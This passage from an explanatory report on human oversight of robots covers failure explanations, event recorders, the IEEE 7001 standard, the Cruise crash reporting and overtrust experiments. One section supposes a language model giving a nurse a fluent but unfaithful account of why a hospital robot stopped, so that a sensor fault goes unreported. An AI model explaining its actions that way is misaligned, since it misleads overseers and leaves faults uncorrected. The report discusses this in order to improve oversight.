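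The researchers analysed the answers of 70 people, 13 to 15 in each of five groups. People became significantly better at identifying the cause of a failure when the explanation included the reason than when it named only the failed action. Mentioning the last completed action also helped, compared with no explanation. Explanations with both worked best, especially for internal faults that people couldn't see in the pictures.

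By this standard, "entered the corridor, then stopped because the laser detected a person" on the hospital robot's screen would help the porter more than "navigation error". People in the experiment did perform better, but they only had to identify a solution on a screen, which is easier than dealing with a real robot. The experiment also had only six possible causes, each with one solution, and the researchers knew the right answer when they wrote the explanations.

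In a second experiment, a trained model generated the explanations, and the researchers analysed the answers of 41 people. Those who read the model's explanations identified causes significantly better than those who read none. They also identified solutions better, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Given that result and groups of only 12 to 15 people, the paper's claim that the model's explanations were just as effective as handwritten ones is too strong.

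About 18% of the explanations of failures were wrong across the versions of the model that Das and colleagues trained. Some blamed a control fault on an object being too far away. A worker who believed this would move the object and leave the fault unrepaired.

### Warning people about the next movement

People who only need to predict a robot's next movement have no time for so much detail. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested very short messages on 64 students in a driving simulator. The students steered the car along a 12-kilometre course, and it braked automatically for hazards such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. A voice told one group what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another group why ("Obstacle ahead") and a third group both. The fourth group heard no message.

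Of six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, only one differed significantly between the groups. Drivers ran over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times when they heard only what the car was doing, and 1.06 times when they also heard why. According to the paper's abstract, hearing only the reason improved driving, but the detailed results show no difference between that and hearing nothing. With six measures and 16 people in each group, a single difference could be partly due to chance.

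The students liked the car better when it gave a reason. Those who heard both messages drove best but also felt anxious. A carmaker that chose its messages by customer satisfaction might therefore reject the safest combination. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" by itself made drivers passive, as if the car were responsible for steering too.

The car braked for real hazards, so the experiment can't show whether a reason helps people recognise a needless stop.

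The timing of an explanation also matters. University of Michigan researchers found that explanations increased trust only when the car gave them before it acted, according to DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*. This doesn't show whether passengers or drivers acted more safely. *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, a Stanford dissertation, covers four experiments, two of them in a real car on public roads. Drivers strongly preferred to know what the car was about to do, and advance alerts made them less anxious, but too much information overwhelmed them.

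A robot can also signal its intentions without words. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) reports that people find a robot easier to understand when it uses its body to explain itself than when it speaks. The hospital robot could slow down gradually before an ordinary stop, which would warn the porter sooner than a spoken message. An emergency stop leaves no time to slow down gradually, so the porter also needs to keep a safe distance.

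People can learn to predict a robot before they work near it. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a method in which people watch a robot take both good and poor routes, describe what they think guides its choices, and then predict its route in new places. The study measures people's understanding by their predictions, which is a better test than asking whether they feel they understand.

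### Explanations from language models

A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can turn a robot's data into fluent sentences and answer questions about them. So far, there is little evidence that this makes people safer.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that explanations did not significantly change people's trust in a language model's plans. People seemed to care more about whether the plans were correct. The explanations could still have raised trust in good plans and lowered it in bad ones, leaving average trust unchanged.

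*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) studies a robotic guide dog that uses a language model to explain its movements. The study compares explanations based only on obstacles with explanations that also cover turns and the end of the path. One version also uses a longer history of camera images so that it would miss fewer obstacles. Each explanation was limited to 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words, and people rated its quality and their trust in the robot. These ratings don't show whether people avoid more obstacles, and a blind person may be unable to tell that a reassuring description is wrong.

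One way to reduce invention in a robot's explanations is to base them on a formal store of facts and rules about its world. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) describes such a system but leaves its effects on people's trust and collaboration to later experiments. The system could still repeat an error in the facts it receives, such as a reflection that the hospital robot's software has recorded as a person.

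*How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of work on robots with language models, warns that these models often make people trust and rely on robots too much. Fluent language may contribute, because a confident sentence can sound just as convincing when it is wrong.

### How a good explanation can mislead

An explanation is faithful if it describes what caused the robot's behaviour. The hospital robot's braking software and its language model may be separate programs. If a nurse asks why the robot stopped, the language model might use the latest camera image, which shows the porter, and answer that the robot stopped to let him pass. This sounds plausible, so the nurse has no reason to report a fault, and the robot will stop for the next steel trolley too.

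Engineers can test whether an explanation is faithful by replaying the recorded scene without the supposed cause. For example, if a robot's explanation is that it stopped for a porter, but it still stops when they remove him from the data, he wasn't the reason.

Even a faithful explanation can be wrong about the world. "I detected a person" correctly describes why the hospital robot braked, though nobody was there. If a marker has shifted, a bone-milling robot can correctly report that it is following the plan while it cuts in the wrong place, and the report might make the surgeon more confident in the cut. It would be safer for the robot to show its evidence as well, such as how closely the marker positions still match the bone.

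Explanations also take time to read, about ten seconds for 40 words. In the earlier example, one person could oversee 21 robots that each needed 30 seconds of help after ten minutes of work. If the overseer reads a 40-word explanation and still has to examine the scene for just as long, each intervention takes 40 seconds and the fan-out falls to 16. If the explanation saves 15 seconds of searching, each intervention takes 25 seconds and the fan-out rises to 25. An explanation that overseers have to verify from scratch may reduce the number of robots they can oversee.

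A misleading explanation can also make the overseer look more responsible than they were. Knowing what was happening is one of the usual conditions for blame, and a company might use the explanation to claim that the overseer knew, even though it had misinformed them.

### The ethical black box

Investigators need a record made at the time of an accident because they can't rely on an explanation the robot produces afterwards. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), by the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka, proposes that robots carry an event recorder similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store data on the robot's internal state and from its sensors. Winfield and Jirotka call the recorder "ethical" because they think people can't be held properly accountable without such a record, not because it judges whether the robot behaved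 ethically.

For the hospital robot, a useful record would include:

- the robot's identity, its operator and its software version
- time-stamped sensor readings, position and battery level
- commands to the wheels and brakes
- each decision and, if possible, the reason for it
- messages to and from the overseer.

Most of this needs little storage. If the robot stores 200 readings of four bytes each, ten times a second, it produces about 29 megabytes an hour. Video at five megabits a second produces more than two gigabytes an hour, so a manufacturer may want to keep only the last few hours unless something happens. The robot must then detect an accident, or someone must save the recording before it is deleted. Video from a hospital also shows patients who never agreed to be filmed, which is a reason to limit who can see it and for how long.

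Investigators can't find every cause in a robot's recorded data. After the Tempe crash, the car's data showed that the software had delayed braking, but investigators needed evidence from Uber to learn why. If software learned from examples, the log may not contain a reason that a person can understand. Storing the exact inputs and the software version at least lets engineers rerun the software with one thing changed.

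### IEEE 7001 and staged accidents

IEEE 7001, a transparency standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, is also based on the idea that different groups need different explanations. It covers users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group, it defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) up to 5.

For users, the lowest level above zero requires information such as a manual with examples. The next levels require, in order, training material, a way to ask the robot why it has just done something, and a way to ask what it would do in another situation. At the top level, the robot explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user. Continuous explanation is not always desirable for a busy overseer, so a higher level isn't automatically safer. For investigators, higher levels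 require better records, including what the robot decided and why.

A robot can have different levels of transparency for different groups. The hospital robot might need only a simple signal for bystanders but a recorder that captures detailed data for investigators. Buyers and regulators can use the standard to set these levels, but it doesn't specify which level a particular robot needs. Companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to.

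RoboTIPS, a British research project led by Jirotka and Winfield, developed the ethical black box further and staged accidents to study how they could be investigated. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2021) describes an invented case in which a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor of her home while her care robot wanders aimlessly. The robot should have called for help when she stopped moving, but apparently didn't. In the method the paper describes, volunteers play the woman, the witnesses and the investigators, and the investigators combine interviews with the robot's records.

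The organisers of a staged accident know what happened, so they can check the investigators' conclusions. They could measure how much the recorder helps by giving its data to one team and only witness statements to another. The 2021 paper mainly sets out the method, so it isn't evidence that recorders lead to better conclusions. Employees in a real investigation may also have reasons to keep quiet that volunteers don't, such as protecting their jobs.

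### What Cruise told the regulators

The crash of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how a company can have a detailed record and still fail to explain what happened. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate its response, published its findings in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The crash happened in four steps:

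1. A car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road, and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The driver fled.
2. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and then stopped.
3. Its software wrongly classified the collision as an impact on the car's side. It didn't recognise that she was under the car, so it began to pull over out of traffic.
4. The car dragged her for about 20 feet (six metres), reaching 7.7 mph, before it stopped again. She was seriously injured.

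The next day, Cruise staff met officials from the city, the California DMV and NHTSA. They tried to play a video of the whole event, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging clearly, or at all. The staff didn't mention the dragging aloud, even though more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. Quinn Emanuel found that the staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself". Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA and out of what it told journalists.

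On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the United States and recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine senior managers and cut about a quarter of its staff.

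In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA over its reporting. It also admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need. The crash also made that decision more likely.

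Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not conclude that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive them. The effect on the regulators was much the same as if Cruise had meant to deceive them. They had to decide whether the cars could stay on the road, and the most important fact was that one had moved with a person underneath it. Cruise could have told them this in one sentence without knowing why the software had failed.

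Better recorders wouldn't have prevented this omission, because Cruise controlled the data and chose what to say about it. Tesla kept its crash descriptions from the public for a time, but Cruise left a crucial fact out of its report to the regulator. A rule giving regulators direct access to the original recording soon after a serious crash would make them less dependent on the company's account. Regulators would also need engineers who can read the data and enough time to watch the full video.

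## How is human oversight of robots studied, and how far can the results be trusted?

Companies own the robots, the recordings and the workplaces, so researchers who study how people oversee robots often depend on them, as regulators depended on Cruise for the facts after its crash. Researchers without access have to watch public videos, interview people or stage failures in a laboratory. The choice of method can change the result. In one group's online experiments, many people stopped following a robot after it made a mistake. But when the same group staged an emergency in a real building, people followed a robot that had just wandered in circles.

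### Fieldwork and interviews

In an ethnography, a researcher spends weeks or years in a workplace, watching people and asking about their work. The factory studies used this method and found that operators monitored a robot by its sound, which a questionnaire designer would probably not have thought to ask about. Fieldwork is less useful for measuring how often something happens, because the researcher sees only a few sites and people may work more carefully when watched.

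Interviews can cover years of experience. Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people for *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*. All had worked repeatedly with robots, some remotely and some side by side. Senaratne and colleagues argue that how much a person needs to know changes with the task, the surroundings and the robot's abilities, whereas earlier research often assumed that an overseer should know as much as possible at all times. An overseer's knowledge can be missing, incomplete, late, wrong or excessive. For example, someone who follows every movement of a robot that is working well has less attention for one that is having problems.

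Interviewees can describe only the problems they know about. If an overseer never noticed a failure, it won't come up.

### Video of cars in traffic

Video lets researchers replay the same few seconds to work out who moved first and how others responded. Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied self-driving cars this way in *The Halting Problem* (2023), analysing 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos filmed by enthusiasts riding in the cars.

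University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) gives the example of a family of four waiting at the kerb of a residential street with no crossing. A driverless car slows down, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops next to them for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car moves off, and they jump back onto the pavement. Nobody is hurt, so a count of collisions would not include this incident.

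Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, explains how road users combine elements of movement, such as their speed, position and the gaps they leave, to make and accept offers. In one example, a driverless car slowed down and seemed to offer a family the chance to cross. They declined, and by the time they changed their minds, it was about to leave. Brown's project has since concentrated on timing, according to Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026).

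The method can also show what leads a driver to take over. In *The Moment That The Driver Takes Over*, Song and Shangguan used other people's YouTube videos to study how drivers interpret a self-driving car's movements as signs of a coming risk. A simulator can measure how long a takeover lasts, but the time alone doesn't show what the driver was reacting to.

Brown's team used public videos because companies treat their cars' performance on the road as a trade secret. Enthusiasts decide what to film and upload, so their videos can't show how often a problem occurs. The footage also doesn't record what the car's software detected.

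### Accident reports and incident data

Official investigators can often obtain records that companies withhold from researchers. Those who investigated the Tempe crash, for example, could reconstruct what the software and the operator did in the six seconds before impact. But knowing how an accident ended can make an earlier warning look more obvious than it was at the time.

Incident databases cover more cases in less detail, and they depend on what people report and how they describe it. They also leave out most successful interventions. If overseers prevent 99 accidents and fail to prevent one, the database contains only the failure. To measure how well overseers perform, researchers also need records of the other 99.

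### Simulators, hidden operators and online tests

In a simulator, researchers can give every participant the same failure and know exactly when it began. They can also test situations that would be too dangerous on a road or in an operating theatre. But participants know that a mistake won't hurt anyone, and they usually expect something to go wrong.

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is acting by itself. This lets researchers test how people react to abilities that engineers haven't built yet. But the hidden person may behave more sensibly than real software would, or behave differently from one participant to the next. The study also can't show how often the finished robot would fail.

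Virtual reality can simulate an emergency, but it can't put participants in real danger. In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023) chose it for life-or-death emergencies because staging them in the real world would be too difficult. Their system can record movements that a questionnaire can't capture reliably, such as how far people stay from a robot.

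Online experiments are the cheapest way to recruit hundreds of people. In some, participants judge a written or filmed scenario, and in others they make choices, as in the drone oversight experiment. Researchers have little control over what else participants are doing during the experiment. How someone judges a written account of an accident also doesn't show what they would do with a few seconds to act.

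### What researchers measure

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Count the share of failures that people notice | Someone who objects to everything scores 100%, so researchers must count false alarms too |
| Response time | Time the interval from the start of a failure to the person's first action | The action may be wrong, and failures that nobody noticed have no response time |
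| Gaze | Record where the eyes point | People can look at something without understanding it |
| Freeze-probe test (SAGAT) | Pause the simulation and ask what is happening | Nobody can pause a real emergency |
| Workload questionnaire | Ask people to rate such things as mental effort, time pressure and frustration | One rating for a whole session can hide a few overloaded minutes |
| Trust scale | Ask people how far they agree with statements about the robot | People may act differently from what they say |

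In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the researcher stops the simulation at a random moment and asks the overseer questions such as which robot has stopped, why it stopped and where another will be in a minute. These questions cover the three parts of situation awareness, and the researcher compares the answers with the simulator's record. Senaratne and colleagues point out that the questions can change the result, because a person asked about batteries may watch them more closely afterwards.

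Researchers can also ask people to rate their own awareness after the session. This is easier, but people forget details and may not know that they missed something important. An expert observer can rate them instead, but the observer sees only what they do and say.

Another measure is how long a person takes to realise that a robot needs help. Researchers can track this throughout a session without pausing it, as long as they know when the robot began to need help.

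In *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)*, Frering, Eder and colleagues (2022) planned to estimate people's trust and workload without interrupting them, by combining data such as reaction times and gaze with the participants' own ratings. They intended to test experienced rescue workers, who would be harder to recruit than students but more like the robot's future users.

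### When answers and actions disagree

People can say they trust a robot less and still follow it. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) describes online experiments in which people had to find their way out of a maze. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to use a robot guide. In one version, they could earn a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly. After the robot guided them badly, many said they trusted it less but still chose to use it again, because they thought a poor guide was better than none.

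In another version of the maze, participants had to imagine an emergency and get out in time to "survive". After one failure, the number who chose the robot fell by 50%, compared with 30% in the bonus version. Participants' choices also closely matched their stated trust, so trust ratings predicted behaviour better in this version than in the bonus version.

Wagner and colleagues also describe a field experiment by other researchers in which a robot asked people to let it into a locked student dormitory. Of the 15 people who recognised that it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in. They would probably have given much more cautious answers in a survey about suspicious robots.

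Researchers who ask "Did you trust the robot?" may not be measuring what they intend, because participants may understand the word "trust" differently. Wagner and colleagues gave 128 people short stories and asked whether a character's decision showed trust. Participants' answers matched the study's definition 93% of the time for stories designed to involve trust, but only 66% of the time for stories designed not to.

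### The staged emergency

The best-known conflict between online and physical experiments comes from *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without telling them the study's true purpose, according to *In emergencies, should you trust a robot?* (2016).

A robot, secretly controlled by an experimenter, led each participant to a meeting room. It took some participants straight there, but with others it first moved in circles in a nearby room. While the participant read an article and completed a survey, the researchers filled the corridor with harmless artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. When the participant came out, the robot pointed away from the route they had taken in, and its direction conflicted with an emergency exit sign.

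All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had just seen it perform badly. The other 16 took part in exploratory tests of different failures. Robinette's totals for all 42 participants, quoted in R&D World, imply that 11 of these 16 followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. In their 2018 article, Wagner and colleagues count one more person as following or waiting. In one test, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

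Although the groups were small, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the robot's mistake had made half of people refuse to follow it, the probability of all 13 people in the main experiment still following it would have been about one in 8,000.

### Why did the building give a different result?

Most participants said they had noticed the robot's earlier mistake, so they hadn't simply missed it. Wagner and colleagues consider several other explanations:

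- People may have thought that a mistake on the way to a meeting said little about how the robot would behave in an emergency.
- They may not have felt at risk. Some saw and smelled the smoke but assumed that it was part of the experiment or that they weren't in immediate danger.
- People under stress may accept directions more readily and focus on the most obvious route. Many participants didn't notice the exit sign because they were watching the robot.

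The Georgia Tech Research Institute adds that the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. Its physical presence may also have mattered. Wagner and colleagues describe another experiment in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it told them by video.

The two kinds of experiment also presented the choice differently. In the online maze, participants had to decide whether to use the robot's help, which gave them a reason to think about its record. In the building, nobody asked participants to decide, and they simply opened a door and saw a robot pointing. A person who never considers another exit may follow the robot without deciding to trust it, so "overtrust" may be the wrong name for some of this behaviour. When asked, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues think they inferred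 this afterwards from their actions.

The online and physical experiments differed in too many ways to show which explanation is right. Researchers could repeat the staged emergency and change one thing at a time, such as having the robot ask "Do you want to follow me?" or making the exit sign impossible to miss.

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the 2016 paper concludes that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly show when they are malfunctioning. The paper's results cast doubt on the second option, because people accepted the robot's guidance even when an experimenter had said it was broken.

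### What later studies found

Nayyar and Wagner (2020) again used an online simulation in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, with 480 people in eight groups of about 60. A robot first led each person to a meeting room, either directly or by a needlessly long route. An emergency then began, and the person had 40 seconds to get out. The robot either led the way or pointed to another robot farther along the route. Some participants also saw a crowd running in the opposite direction.

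| Share who followed the robot | No earlier mistake | Earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leads, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Robot leads, crowd goes the other way | 45% | 12% |
| Robots point, no crowd | 27% | 19% |
| Robots point, crowd goes the other way | 2% | 3% |

The drop from 75% to 60% could be due to chance in groups of this size, but the drop from 45% to 12% almost certainly isn't. The robot's mistake seems to have mattered more when people could see an alternative. This fits the idea that participants in the building followed the robot partly because they didn't notice another option. The 2020 experiment doesn't confirm that idea, because everyone in it was sitting at a computer.

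A direct replication would repeat the staged emergency with a physical robot, preferably in another laboratory. Apart from work by Wagner's own group, his 2021 paper *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* could name only one test of a physical evacuation robot with people. In that 2015 test, which predates the Robinette paper, about 12% of evacuees followed the robot's guidance. The 100% figure comes from people who were alone in one building with one robot, and other settings may produce much lower figures. Wagner argues that researchers can't assume a laboratory result will hold in a real emergency, and that real-world experiments should support findings from simulations.

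### Waiting for rare failures

Real-world studies of oversight need many hours of observation when the robot is reliable. If a robot fails once in 1,000 hours and its overseer misses 5% of the failures, the overseer misses one failure every 20,000 hours on average. Observing ten misses would then take about 200,000 hours. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 100 years to collect those hours, though a company with 100 overseers, each watching one robot, could do it in a year.

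If overseers missed 10 of 200 failures, the true miss rate could still be anywhere between about 2% and 9%. Comparing two designs takes even longer. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new display cuts misses from 5% to 2.5%, researchers would need about 900 failures with each display, or 1.8 million hours in total. They would also need another way to discover the misses, because overseers can't report failures they didn't notice.

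Researchers solve this problem in the laboratory by making failures frequent. If a simulated robot fails every six minutes, 40 people in one-hour sessions will see a total of 400 failures and miss 20 of them at the same 5% rate. But these failures happen 10,000 times as often as the real ones. Participants soon learn to expect them, and dealing with them keeps people busy, so they may never experience the boredom of the real job.

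Suppose overseers in the laboratory catch 95% of failures and wrongly object to 2% of sound decisions. After months of uneventful work, they might become more reluctant to intervene and object to only 0.1% of sound decisions. If they could still tell failures from sound decisions equally well, they would catch about 73% of failures and miss 27%, compared with 5% in the laboratory. Readers can estimate this effect when a study reports false alarms as well as misses.

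Another approach is to show each participant only one failure, after two hours in which nothing goes wrong. At a miss rate of 5%, observing ten misses would take 200 participants and about 400 hours. This is much closer to real supervision, but still very different from supervising a robot that has run for six months without a failure.

Experiments can also favour failures that are easy to notice. Before the maze experiments in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), the researchers tried out several ways for the robot to fail. They dropped four because people took too long to notice or didn't understand what had gone wrong. In one, the robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Dropping these failures made sense in a study of how people react to a mistake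 they have noticed. But the final experiments therefore reveal little about failures that people are slow to notice, which may be the most dangerous kind when a person is overseeing a robot.

### Who takes part, and who lets researchers in

College students are reasonable participants in a study of building evacuation, because most people in a real evacuation have no training with robots either. They are poor stand-ins for surgeons or experienced remote agents. In the tunnel study, for example, testing only novices would have been misleading about both the timing and the value of human help. But some problems found in students, such as complacency, affect professionals too.

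Short sessions are another problem, because a participant who meets a robot for an hour may be curious or nervous and has had no time to develop shortcuts. A worker who has removed plastic from the same vehicle 50 times behaves differently, but researchers can observe this only if the company lets them into the workplace.

Companies with good safety records have more reason to give researchers access, and managers may choose whom the researchers can interview. Researchers should state who selected the sites and participants, and whether the company could change the text before publication.

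Robotaxi companies don't disclose how often their remote staff intervene, so outsiders can't judge how well those staff perform. Publishing the rate alone wouldn't solve this, because it can fall either when the robot improves or when its overseers miss more failures. Suppose a robot fails 100 times a month and its overseers catch 90 of the failures. If they become complacent and catch only 60, interventions fall by a third and the robot appears to have improved. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers also need a count of failures that doesn't depend on the overseers.

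### A sequence of studies for one new robot

Suppose a company wants to introduce ten driverless forklifts, watched by overseers at a desk. It could combine the methods in this order:

1. **Fieldwork.** Researchers spend several weeks in the warehouse, including night shifts. They record how loads get stuck, who clears them, which shortcuts people take and what else the overseers will have to do. They also study accident reports about similar vehicles. This gives them a list of failures to test, including some that are hard to notice.
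2. **A hidden operator.** Before the software is ready, a trained person secretly controls a slow forklift with no load in a closed area. Workers respond to its lights and movements, while a safety officer holds a separate stop control. The researchers look for misunderstandings, such as workers who think a stopped vehicle can't restart.
3. **Simulation.** Future overseers, not students, supervise simulated forklifts during long shifts alongside their usual paperwork. Some see frequent failures, so that researchers can compare designs, and others see a single failure late in the shift. The researchers measure misses, false alarms and response times, and decide beforehand which results would be good enough to continue.
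4. **Monitored deployment.** The company starts with a few forklifts behind barriers and then adds more. It records every request and intervention. Independent reviewers look for missed failures in sensor logs, damage reports and stock counts, which don't depend on what the overseer noticed. The company agrees in advance which results would make it stop, and repeats the simulator tests after major software changes.

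If ten forklifts each run for 4,000 hours a year and fail on average once in 1,000 hours, they will fail about 40 times in the first full year. If the overseers catch all 40 failures, the company can be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 7% of such failures. Showing with the same confidence that they miss fewer than 1% would take about 300 failures without a miss, or more than seven years at this rate.
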